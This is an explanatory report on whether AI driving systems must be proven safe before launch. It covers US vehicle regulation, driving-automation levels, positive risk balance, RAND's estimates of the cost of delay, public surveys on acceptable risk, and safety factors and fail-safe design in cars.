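# Proof of safety before launch for AI that can kill, with driving systems as the main case

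## What proof before launch means, and how cars reach American roads

Software trained largely on recorded examples of driving can steer, accelerate and brake many new cars. Manufacturers keep changing that software after they sell the cars, through wireless over-the-air (OTA) updates. In the United States, no federal agency has to approve the software before a car goes on sale, or an update before it is sent to cars already on the road.

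On 21 November 2026, Tesla announced that it was sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software that drives its cars while the owner watches, to a first group of American customers, with wide release to follow in December. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that the new version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, and adds that Tesla has not said how it defines a critical intervention or what baseline it used. A federal investigation into crashes of cars with Tesla's driving software covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to The Next Web (2026), though the older cars run a cut-down version and may never get version 15. Tesla may have good evidence for its claim, but federal law did not require it to show that evidence to anyone before sending the update.

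A requirement that a company prove such a system safe by design before launch combines several demands, and a person can accept or reject each one.

A strict proof, like that of a mathematical theorem, rules out the opposite conclusion, while evidence only makes a conclusion more likely. A thousand test drives without a failure are evidence that a car brakes for pedestrians, but it may still fail to brake on the next drive.

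"By design" means that confidence in a car's safety comes from how the car works. An engineer might point, for example, to a second computer that takes over the brakes when the main one fails. An engineer who argues from track record instead counts crashes per mile, without examining how the car works. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions, because a poorly designed system may go millions of miles without a crash if attentive drivers keep correcting its mistakes.

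Proof before launch means showing that a product is safe before releasing it. The alternative is to release the product, watch what it does and correct it, which reveals faults that nobody thought to test for but exposes the public to them in the meantime. Carmakers' own engineering standards already assume that safety is settled before launch. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the engineer Koopman and the law professor Widen (2024), describes an industry that presumes a vehicle is safe once series production begins and treats any safety defect found later as a failure of development or manufacturing. However, American law does not require an outsider to check the work before the car is sold.

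The same question arises for medical AI and chatbots, which can also contribute to a death. Driving is the main case because governments count road deaths and engineers have been writing safety standards for cars far longer than for the other two.

### What "safe" means in law

The U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. This definition allows some risk but sets no numerical limit.

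Americans live with considerable risk on the road. In *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*, Owens gives 36,096 road deaths for 2019, or 1.1 for every 100 million miles driven, compared with 4.74 in 1970. He wrote as deputy head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cars stayed on sale at both rates, but the judgment of what risk is "unreasonable" changes over time, and the danger people tolerated in 1970 would look scandalous in a new car today.

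Engineers have borrowed the phrase "unreasonable risk" without making it much more exact. ISO 26262, the international standard for failures in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable by "valid societal moral concepts". According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers in practice list the hazards, reduce each one until its risk seems acceptable, and then call the vehicle safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. UL 4600, a later standard written for autonomous vehicles, covers the risk of the whole vehicle and includes damage to property as well as injury to people.

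Makers of driving software usually argue that it is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Engineers call this criterion positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA has historically looked instead for a breach of a specific rule, or for a defect that it can connect with a pattern of crashes or other losses. A system could therefore crash less often than people do and still contain an unreasonable risk, if it keeps making one dangerous mistake. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after some of them drove through construction zones at speed. (In a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners of a defect and fix it free, in a workshop or by software.) Waymo also came under scrutiny because its cars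 repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but the human does the driving. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, while the human must watch the road and stay responsible. At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must be able to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone ready to take over but works only within stated conditions, and a Level 5 system would work without those limits.

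The important boundary for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems up to Level 2 are driver assistance, which NHTSA says a human must "continuously" supervise. Systems from Level 3 up are called automated driving systems (ADS) in law and in the industry, meaning hardware and software that together do the whole driving task. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2 driver assistance. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4 and carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

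Driver assistance and Level 4 cars require different proof of safety. A human is supposed to catch driver assistance's mistakes, so proving it safe partly means showing that people stay alert while supervising a machine that is nearly always right. A Level 4 car has no driver to catch its mistakes, so the proof has to cover everything the car might meet.

In practice, developers limit a system to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which it is designed to work. A safety claim for dry city streets doesn't cover snow. Older safety engineering relied on a human operator to respect such limits, as when a pilot decides not to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated car has to enforce its own limits by refusing trips that would leave the ODD and by coping when conditions change unexpectedly. Companies also change the limits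 as they gain experience. Waymo, for example, suspended its freeway service after the construction-zone incidents.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced that February, defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3 the human may bring the car to this state, but at Levels 4 and 5 the system must do so alone. Stopping can lower the risk of a crash but create another risk, such as by blocking a fire engine. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 occasions on which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. No incident definitively harmed anyone.

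The safety case is meant to bring all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The author starts with a broad claim, for example that the car will not pose an unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its ODD, and breaks it into narrower ones: that the sensors detect a person in dark clothing at a given distance, that the software predicts where the person will walk, and that the brakes can stop the car in the space left. Each narrow claim needs support from a test, a calculation or an analysis of what could fail, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for claims that lack it.

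Under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case also defines "safe", so a case can be complete and well organised and still set too low a standard. Catching this weakness depends largely on who reads the case and whether that reader can reject it.

### Standards, self-certification and defects

American car regulation is still based on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Under the act, the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which are binding performance rules for vehicles and their equipment. The U.S. Code requires that each standard be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms".

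The manufacturer alone then declares that its vehicle meets the standards, a process called self-certification. The declaration appears on a label permanently fixed to the vehicle, and under the U.S. Code nobody may issue it who, "in exercising reasonable care", has reason to know that it is materially false or misleading. NHTSA (2020) gives two conditions for sale, neither of which requires the agency to inspect the vehicle: the vehicle must comply with the standards, and a manufacturer exercising reasonable care must have certified that it does.

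Owens acknowledges that the standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. Everything else, including driving software, falls under a general rule against unreasonable risks to safety. NHTSA enforces that rule after launch by investigating possible defects and requiring recalls.

Tesla itself certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi without the usual human controls, and put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into the technical data behind the certification and into whether Tesla had decided for itself that some of the standards did not apply to this kind of car.

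NHTSA decides before launch only when a manufacturer wants to sell a vehicle that breaks a standard. The manufacturer must then apply for an exemption, and Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* puts the limit for full commercial use at 2,500 vehicles a year. The robotaxi company Zoox obtained an exemption in NHTSA's policy package of 30 July 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The legal news site Mondaq (2026) reports that it was the first for the commercial deployment of robotaxis built without features such as steering wheels or pedals. The need for an exemption depends on the vehicle's equipment, so a robotaxi that keeps its wheel and pedals and meets the standards doesn't need one, however badly its software drives. States can still block it, since they control licensing, registration and traffic law, and some of them require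 permits for autonomous vehicles or forbid operation without a driver.

Europe and many other places use type approval, under which an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Tesla's supervised driving system is available in European countries that accepted a Dutch approval from April 2026. Singapore's transport ministry said in May that it had not evaluated the system because the system lacked type approval under the relevant United Nations rules.

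### The missing test of driving

No federal standard yet tests how well software drives. In its September 2026 strategy for automated vehicles, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, had said in July that the agency would begin by asking the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" such a vehicle needs, with tests to measure them. He hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term. By September, according to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency was preparing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency gathers comments before it proposes a rule.

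The test methods are unfinished too. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described research on simulation, on track tests that mix virtual and physical objects, and on independent recorders to check what a car did on the road. The rule changes listed in the same report concern lamps, windshield wipers and defrosters, and the gear-shift interlock. The existing standards for all of these assume a human at the controls. According to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), the proposal for automated vehicles that NHTSA published in October 2026 was also about lighting. It would make cyan the standard colour for optional lamps that mark a car as automated.

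The closest thing to a driving test in the federal rules is FMVSS No. 127, the automatic emergency braking standard that NHTSA issued in 2024. Most manufacturers must comply from September 2029. According to Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, a car must brake by itself for pedestrians and for a vehicle ahead, with some of the vehicle tests run at up to about 62 miles per hour. Further tests check that the car does not brake unnecessarily. The standard covers only a small part of driving, yet in the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline by two years. The 2029 date stands unless the agency completes that change.

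Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic Emergency Braking "Has Not Progressed" as Expected* quotes NHTSA's explanation that manufacturers might otherwise be unable to certify their vehicles and so could not sell them. Any binding test before sale has this effect, so the choice of test is a serious matter.

Owens gave the agency's earlier reason for having no standard for automated driving. The law requires tests that anyone can repeat with the same result, and he thought it impossible to write them while designs were still changing and nobody knew how the technology would perform. His precedent was air bags, which NHTSA made compulsory before it understood the early designs well enough. They killed or seriously injured people who sat too close to the steering wheel, particularly women. Owens was writing around the start of 2021 and called automated driving far from mature. Waymo has since built a business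 on it, and Morrison now wants a standard that lets a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

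## Arguments and surveys on whether to wait for proof

The United States has no federal test of driving for these systems, so companies largely decide for themselves when their software is ready for the road. People who want the companies to move quickly point out that human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so delay also leads to deaths. People who want proof first reply that the companies have a product to sell and that strangers will suffer for their mistakes. Both sides have compared the cars to new drugs.

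### The drug-trial analogy

In a late 2025 New York Times article, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin called for a rapid expansion of automated driving. He thought the crash figures for Waymo's robotaxis had reached the point at which researchers would stop a drug trial early, because the drug works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. In a radio interview, NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he put the reduction in the most serious kinds of crash at more than 90%. Asked about Waymo cars that had illegally passed stopped school buses, he called the problem serious, but said impatient human drivers do the same hundreds of thousands of times a year, while a company can correct its cars with a software update.

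In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier set this essay beside the opposite argument, which he took from one of the two people who wrote the industry book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* (Bishop and Seiberth, 2026). The essay's writer admits that road testing is not strictly a drug trial, but argues that if a new drug had caused so many deaths in a trial, someone would surely have halted it and investigated. The writer adds that no drug company could get round the rules by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway while the trial was running.

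Readers of Schneier's blog objected that drug trials don't work like this. Researchers know that some patients will die during trials of cancer drugs, and they judge a drug by whether more people die in the group taking it than in the group that isn't. By that standard, a robotaxi has failed if human drivers would have killed fewer people over the same miles, and a fatal crash alone doesn't show that.

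The readers are right about deaths, but they leave out the rules that make the comparison trustworthy. A typical trial assigns the drug at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Patients hear about the risks and agree to take part. A committee independent of the company often watches the results and can recommend stopping. *Waymo is Murder*, a flyingpenguin polemic against Slotkin's essay, raises the lack of randomization and blinding. A robotaxi company chooses its own cities, streets and weather, and nobody asks the other people on the road whether they want to take part. NHTSA can press for a recall and some states can withdraw a permit, but neither has to review the results at fixed points, as a trial committee would.

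The same blogger adds that a bug across a whole fleet differs from scattered human mistakes. I think this is the best point in the post, and it applies to the drug analogy too. Unlike one patient's bad reaction, which doesn't spread to other patients, a faulty update can reach thousands of cars in a night.

Slotkin's analogy also supports his argument less than he wants. A large drug trial comes after laboratory work and smaller trials, and even if it ends early because the drug appears to work, the company must submit the results to a regulator before selling the drug. The results also apply only to that drug. Similarly, Waymo's good record doesn't show that cars from a company with no record yet are safe. Because Waymo changes its software and moves into new cities, its record supports its own expansion most strongly where the cars and conditions stay much the same.

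In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 conference paper, London and Danks worked out what the analogy would require. They proposed that a regulator approve an "ensemble" of hardware, software and the conditions in which the vehicle will work. Any change to the ensemble would call for a new evaluation. For example, a delivery truck approved for trips between a few depots would need one before its owner could send it to any address in a city.

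Testing would begin in simulation and on closed sites, where engineers would look for the conditions in which the system fails. It would then move to public roads under close monitoring, starting with easy conditions and moving to harder ones, until the developer and the regulator both agreed that the car could cope by itself. In the last stage, trained engineers would supervise the cars and measure how reliable the system was in ordinary use. London and Danks distinguish this from simply putting cars on the road and recording what happens. They argue that a regulator learns little from a claim of two million miles without an accident unless it comes with details of where the car drove and the conditions it met there.

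Their scheme would be slow for a company that updates its software often, but it offers a middle option between keeping the cars off the road until someone proves them safe and selling them to everyone at once.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by delay. They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They did this under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how much safer ordinary cars become. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that the 10% policy saved more lives in the short term under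 nearly all conditions. In the long term, it saved more lives under every combination they explored.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, autonomous cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and take 40 years to reach 80% of all miles driven. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the law keeps the cars off the market until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Buyers trust them more and they reach 80% of miles in only 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

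The difference arises because most of the benefit comes late. The number of lives saved in a year can be estimated roughly by multiplying the deaths expected without automated cars by the share of miles that automated cars drive and by how much safer they are. With 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the American figure for 2016, cars that drive 1% of the miles and are 10% safer save 37 people a year. Cars that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save about 26,600. If everything starts a year later, the total by 2070 loses one of the late years, when the cars save many lives.

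By the same calculation, cars that unexpectedly turn out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers would cause 37 extra deaths a year while driving 1% of all miles. This is small beside the later gains, provided that someone notices the danger and the company fixes the cars. If nobody fixes them and they reach 80% of all miles, they would cause almost 3,000 extra deaths a year.

The model does not predict which of these futures is likely. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies the cars' initial safety, their rate of improvement and the speed of adoption. Every version of the 10% policy assumes that the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale. Yet Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached such a threshold, and an earlier RAND study had estimated that showing reliability would take hundreds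 of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of driving. Small differences take more miles to detect than large ones, so the policy that does best in the model is also the hardest to apply.

Early crashes could also turn people against the technology. Groves told Transport Topics, in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, that if the public was not ready for deaths, the technology might be put "on ice for 20 years". Early launch has a lead of exactly 20 years in RAND's example, so a halt that long could wipe out most or all of its advantage. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than the headline numbers suggest. (Her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, when the report came out. RAND states that neither he nor his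 employers influenced it.)

Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that promoters present automated cars as the only solution to road deaths, which draws attention away from other ways of making roads safer. RAND's model lets ordinary cars improve, but it compares early automation with late automation, and a government could also put its effort into other safety measures. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 discussion between Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, Koopman thought that features such as automatic emergency braking would do much more for safety in the short term, because manufacturers could fit them to every car straight away. NHTSA now proposes to postpone the deadline for automatic emergency braking.

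### People who never agreed to the risk

Unlike a passenger, a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi hasn't chosen to be exposed to its risks. In the same discussion, Widen described a possible policy of "losses now, gains later", in which companies release cars that are more dangerous than human drivers in the hope of improving them. He said this looks a lot like using people on the highways as guinea pigs. He complained that a filing by Aurora did not make clear whether the company would wait to launch until it was highly confident that its system was safer than a human driver.

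RAND's 10% policy would not allow such a launch if the measurement were accurate. But a company that can't reliably measure a 10% improvement may unintentionally follow Widen's policy. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) call this a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. They add that the future benefit should count for less, partly because it may never arrive.

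One objection is that pedestrians never agreed to teenage drivers either. Groves made this comparison, noting that society lets new drivers on the road with a fairly low standard of skill. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives two reasons why the comparison fails. Young drivers are a small share of traffic, and other drivers often make up for their mistakes. Young drivers also become much safer within a few years. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could be more dangerous than they are now, even if engineers could find no specific fault to fix.

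I don't think consent can be the only test. No town asks each pedestrian to approve each driver, and a rule requiring that would ban all traffic. A public authority judges the risk on everyone else's behalf by issuing licences, which it can also take away. The complaint about consent is strongest where no one independent has judged the software's risk in this way.

### Positive risk balance and its critics

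In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that authorities should license an automated system only if it promises a positive risk balance, meaning less harm than human driving. The commission added that once a system meets that condition, risks that technology can't remove may be acceptable. According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry has since treated positive risk balance as its main guide to acceptable safety.

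The first difficulty is choosing which human drivers to compare against. A new robotaxi has air bags, stability control and automatic emergency braking, and may drive slowly on good roads in fair weather. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, snow and 12-year-old cars. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania alone, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A company could therefore appear to be several times safer than human drivers just by choosing safer roads. A very large safety margin would make these details matter less. In 2021 Koopman wanted driving systems to be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers, partly to allow for error.

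Even an accurate count of deaths can hide a dangerous driving system. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with a death rate 10% below that of ordinary cars, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. The driving software makes each car more dangerous than it would be with a person driving, but the braking more than makes up for this. They call this a "risk subsidy" and think it could happen with driver assistance. They cite Goodall's estimate that, after adjustment, early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. Those cars still did much better than the average American car.

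Koopman goes further with a thought experiment in which total deaths do fall. Every car in America becomes automated overnight, and annual deaths drop from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. The cars easily achieve a positive risk balance, yet Koopman expects that the public would reject them, and thinks it would have good reason to.

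He does not expect anything like this to happen, and the example is less decisive than it looks. Going back to human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, including many children, and that isn't obviously right either. The case is shocking partly because the fault sounds easy to fix. A supporter of positive risk balance could say that the company must fix it at once while the cars stay on the road, perhaps outside school zones. The thought experiment does show that a lower death toll can't excuse a company from correcting a known and avoidable danger.

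A less extreme version is harder to answer. Suppose that riding in a robotaxi carries no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so roughly 22,500 would die each year, far fewer than the 40,000 people who die in all crashes. The extra pedestrian deaths need not come from a single bug. Despite the lower total, pedestrians could justifiably object that they are in more danger while people who can afford the rides are safer.

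Koopman would keep positive risk balance as one requirement among several. A system should also drive defensively, obey traffic rules except for good reason, and put no substantial extra risk on any identifiable group. A good score on one requirement could not make up for failing another. Once a system has met them all, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement.

This approach has a practical advantage for anyone who wants proof before launch, because a regulator can check on a test track whether a car stops for a school bus but can't observe a low death rate in a car that has hardly driven.

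### How safe people want the cars to be

Researchers have tried to find the acceptable level of risk by asking the public. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, whom interviewers approached in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. One group considered ordinary cars and the other self-driving cars. Each person rated statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with varying death rates, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept".

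The researchers then compared the two groups by calculating how low the risk had to be for the same share of each to accept it. For self-driving cars it had to be four to five times lower, a ratio that no respondent had named. The researchers also calculated that half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. For fatal crashes the ratio was 5.5, against 4.7 in China. They also found that people reject the risk of ordinary driving when they see it as a number. Half of the Koreans would accept about one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, while the real rate was 8.5. In China the real rate was about 90 times what half of the respondents would accept. These people live with traffic every day, so the hundredfold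 demand probably reflects attitudes to road deaths in general as much as attitudes to software. The ratio of four or five is more informative, because a general dislike of road deaths should affect both groups.

The same researchers then ran a simpler study, asking 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride either with a taxi driver of average safety or in an equally safe self-driving car. Those who imagined the self-driving car found the risk less acceptable, and the difference came from lower trust in its driving more than from fear. Some of them may not have believed that the car was as safe as they were told. If so, better evidence of its safety could change their answers.

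In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative YouGov sample how much safer than the average human a driver must be before they would accept a ride. Respondents answered with a slider, some about a self-driving car and others about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer, the level at which RAND's permissive policy would allow it to be sold.

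Part of their explanation is that people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Someone who believes this has little reason to hand over to a car that is only slightly better than the average driver, and the people who rated themselves highest did demand the most from the car.

The slider may have confused people, as the researchers acknowledge. "Safer by 75%" is easy to mistake for "safer than 75% of drivers". They used the second wording for the answers in their next study, of 896 people, and the pattern held. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. However, the question still included examples of cars that were 10% or 50% safer, so some confusion may have remained.

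In the third study, they tested whether correcting this self-image would lower the safety people demand. They recruited 1,925 people online and told about half of them that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. Those people lowered their own rating from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less safety from a human driver, but not significantly less from a self-driving car. Across the whole study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Overconfidence is therefore associated with high demands on self-driving cars but may not cause those demands.

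If RAND's early cars attracted so few riders, they would gather experience slowly. This would weaken the case for early launch but not overturn it, because RAND's example allows 40 years for the cars to take over most driving.

More recent polls show widespread reluctance but provide less information about safety thresholds. When UC San Diego surveyed people across the country, over six in ten answered that they would probably or certainly stay out of driverless cars. Some 85% thought the cars would cost ride-hailing and delivery drivers their jobs, so a refusal to ride may not be only about safety. Koopman cites an early 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which a majority were afraid of the technology.

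For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), British researchers held workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, separating drivers from non-drivers. British law requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the researchers asked whether that standard was reasonable. Most participants accepted it, but only once they understood that it meant better than average. They distrusted safety information from manufacturers and most trusted independent certification and results from real roads. They described good driving mainly as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and showing consideration, and seldom in terms of casualty rates. The group was not a representative sample, so the workshops can't show how common these opinions are in Britain, but they do show what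 some people want after a long discussion with experts.

A regulator can reasonably conclude that many people want more safety from software than from a human driver. It can't take the required safety level from the surveys, because the answers shift with the wording and people accept far more danger in daily life than they say they would. Shariff and colleagues also warn that real customers may behave differently from people imagining a future product. People's refusal to ride doesn't settle whether a regulator should allow the cars, because someone who would never get into one may still be safer crossing the street in front of it. Most of these surveys did not cover that.

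## Safety factors and fail-safe design in cars

People who want a self-driving car to be several times safer than a human driver are asking for a margin of safety. Engineers built margins into bridges, lifts and car bodies long before software could drive, and the safety standards for car electronics came from the same tradition. These methods work well for metal parts and wiring, but much less well for software that learned from examples.

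### The safety factor

In mechanical design, a part's safety factor is the load at which it fails divided by the load the designer expects it to carry. If a steel bracket has to carry 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of one tonne, and breaks at 30, its safety factor is 3.

Suppose the real load is 20% higher than the designer expected, the steel is 15% weaker, and the stress is 10% higher than the formula predicts. The bracket now has a strength of 25.5 kilonewtons against an effective load of 13.2. The ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.9, but the bracket holds. With an original factor of 1.2, it would have broken. The designer didn't need to know in advance which of these errors would occur.

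In *Principles of Engineering Safety* (2008), the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson list what a safety factor has to cover: unexpectedly high loads, unexpectedly poor materials, imperfect theories of how a part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can test many samples to measure how much loads and materials vary, but they can't do this for a failure mechanism nobody has discovered.

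The main alternative to a safety factor is probabilistic design. The engineer treats load and strength as quantities that vary, and makes the part strong enough that the load will very rarely exceed the strength. Suppose a bracket's strength averages 30 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 3, the load averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and both follow a bell curve. The gap between them averages 20, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6. The bracket fails if the gap falls to zero, which is 5.5 standard deviations below the average and happens about once in 70 million cases. If the standard deviation of the strength is really 5, the safety factor is still 3, but the bracket fails about once in 10,000 cases.

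The probability calculation therefore reveals a danger that the safety factor hides, but only if the engineer knows the true variation. Rare failures depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where there is least data. Neelke Doorn and Hansson (2011) concluded in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* that the two methods complement each other. They found probabilities useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but thought that in most applications the calculated figure isn't an objective chance of failure. Safety factors work better for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

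### Margins in the federal standards

Several of the FMVSS, the binding federal rules, contain numbers that look like safety factors. In NHTSA's roof test, a laboratory presses a large steel plate down on the roof with increasing force, and the plate must not move more than 127 millimetres before it reaches the required force. For vehicles rated at up to 6,000 pounds fully loaded, NHTSA (2009) doubled that force from 1.5 to 3 times the vehicle's unloaded weight. For a 1,500-kilogram car, the new requirement is about 44 kilonewtons on each side of the roof.

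As NHTSA (2010) noted, people sometimes call this multiple of 3 the strength-to-weight ratio. That name is better than "safety factor" because a car that rolls over at speed can hit the ground with much more force than its resting weight. Part of the multiple therefore covers the expected load, and only the rest is margin. The true safety factor would be the roof's strength divided by the force in a real rollover, which differs from crash to crash.

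FMVSS No. 207, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires a seat to withstand a force of 20 times its own weight, both forwards and backwards. This is the force needed to slow the seat at 20 times the acceleration of gravity, so it represents the load in a violent crash, not a safety margin above it. If the belt is attached to the seat, the seat must bear the belt's load at the same time. FMVSS No. 210, in the same code, sets a fixed force of 5,000 pounds for the anchorages of a lap belt, or about 28 times the weight of an 80-kilogram person.

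A safety factor also depends on what counts as failure. A seat that starts to bend permanently at 20 times its weight might not break until 30 times, so it has one safety factor against bending and another against breaking. *FMVSS INTERPRETATION* (Berndt, 1977) is NHTSA's reply to a company that asked whether the forces in these two standards were "limit loads", under which a part may not bend permanently. The anchorage standard allows permanent bending as long as the anchorage holds the force for the required time.

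For brakes, the federal standard sets limits for failed systems as well as working ones. eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* gives these maximum stopping distances from 100 km/h (62 mph):

| Condition of the brakes | Longest distance allowed | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and working normally | 70 m | 1.0 |
| Antilock system failed | 85 m | 1.2 |
| Hot from repeated braking | 89 m | 1.3 |
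| Front-to-rear brake balancing failed | 110 m | 1.6 |
| One hydraulic circuit or the power unit failed | 168 m | 2.4 |

At a speed of V km/h, the stopping-distance limit in metres is 0.10V + 0.0060V² for normal brakes and 0.10V + 0.0158V² with one circuit failed. The first term allows for the distance the car covers before the brakes take full effect, and the second for the braking itself. The second terms correspond to steady decelerations of about 6.4 and 2.4 metres per second squared, so a car with a failed circuit is allowed to brake only 38% as hard. If two cars brake from 100 km/h and each just meets its limit, the car with the failed circuit is still doing almost 80 km/h where the other has stopped. Its driver can still stop, but may have to steer round whatever is in the way.

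In most of these tests, the car gets several attempts on a dry, nearly level surface and passes if one stop is short enough. A pass shows that the brakes can stop the car within the required distance, but not how reliably they will do so over years of use.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A safety factor makes failure less likely, while fail-safe design limits the harm when a part fails anyway, usually by shutting something down. In a petrol car with a throttle cable, the driver's foot opens the throttle against a spring. If the driver lifts it or the cable snaps, the spring closes the throttle, the engine returns to idle and the car slows down. FMVSS No. 124 has long required a second source of energy to close the throttle, typically another spring, so that one broken spring doesn't leave the engine racing.

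Cutting the engine's power is fairly safe because the driver can still steer and brake. Brakes need a different solution. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. This suits a train because signals keep other trains away from it. A car whose brakes locked whenever a hose leaked could stop suddenly in front of fast traffic, and brakes that released instead would be worse.

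Carmakers split the brakes into two circuits. The pedal pushes on a master cylinder with two chambers, and each chamber feeds its own circuit, often for one front wheel and the diagonally opposite rear wheel. If a hose bursts and one circuit loses its fluid, the other still has its own supply, because the federal standard requires separate compartments in the fluid reservoir. The pedal sinks further than usual, a warning lamp lights, and the remaining circuit stops the car over a longer distance. Split brakes are fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, though less well.

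Steering has an even greater need to keep working after a fault, because shutting it down is not a safe response. At 110 km/h a car covers about 31 metres a second. If its wheels suddenly pointed straight ahead on a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre, it would be half a metre off its line after one second and almost two metres off after two. By then it would be partly in the next lane or off the road.

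In a car with ordinary power steering, the driver can still turn the wheels if the electric motor fails, because a steel shaft connects them to the steering wheel, though steering takes more effort. Steer-by-wire replaces the shaft with sensors, computers and motors. Full brake-by-wire similarly removes the hydraulic link between pedal and brakes. Without these links, the electronics have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, so designers duplicate the power supply, the wiring, the computer and the motor.

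The system must also work out which part has failed. If two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Designers may fit three sensors and have the system follow the majority, or have each channel check itself and switch off when it finds a fault.

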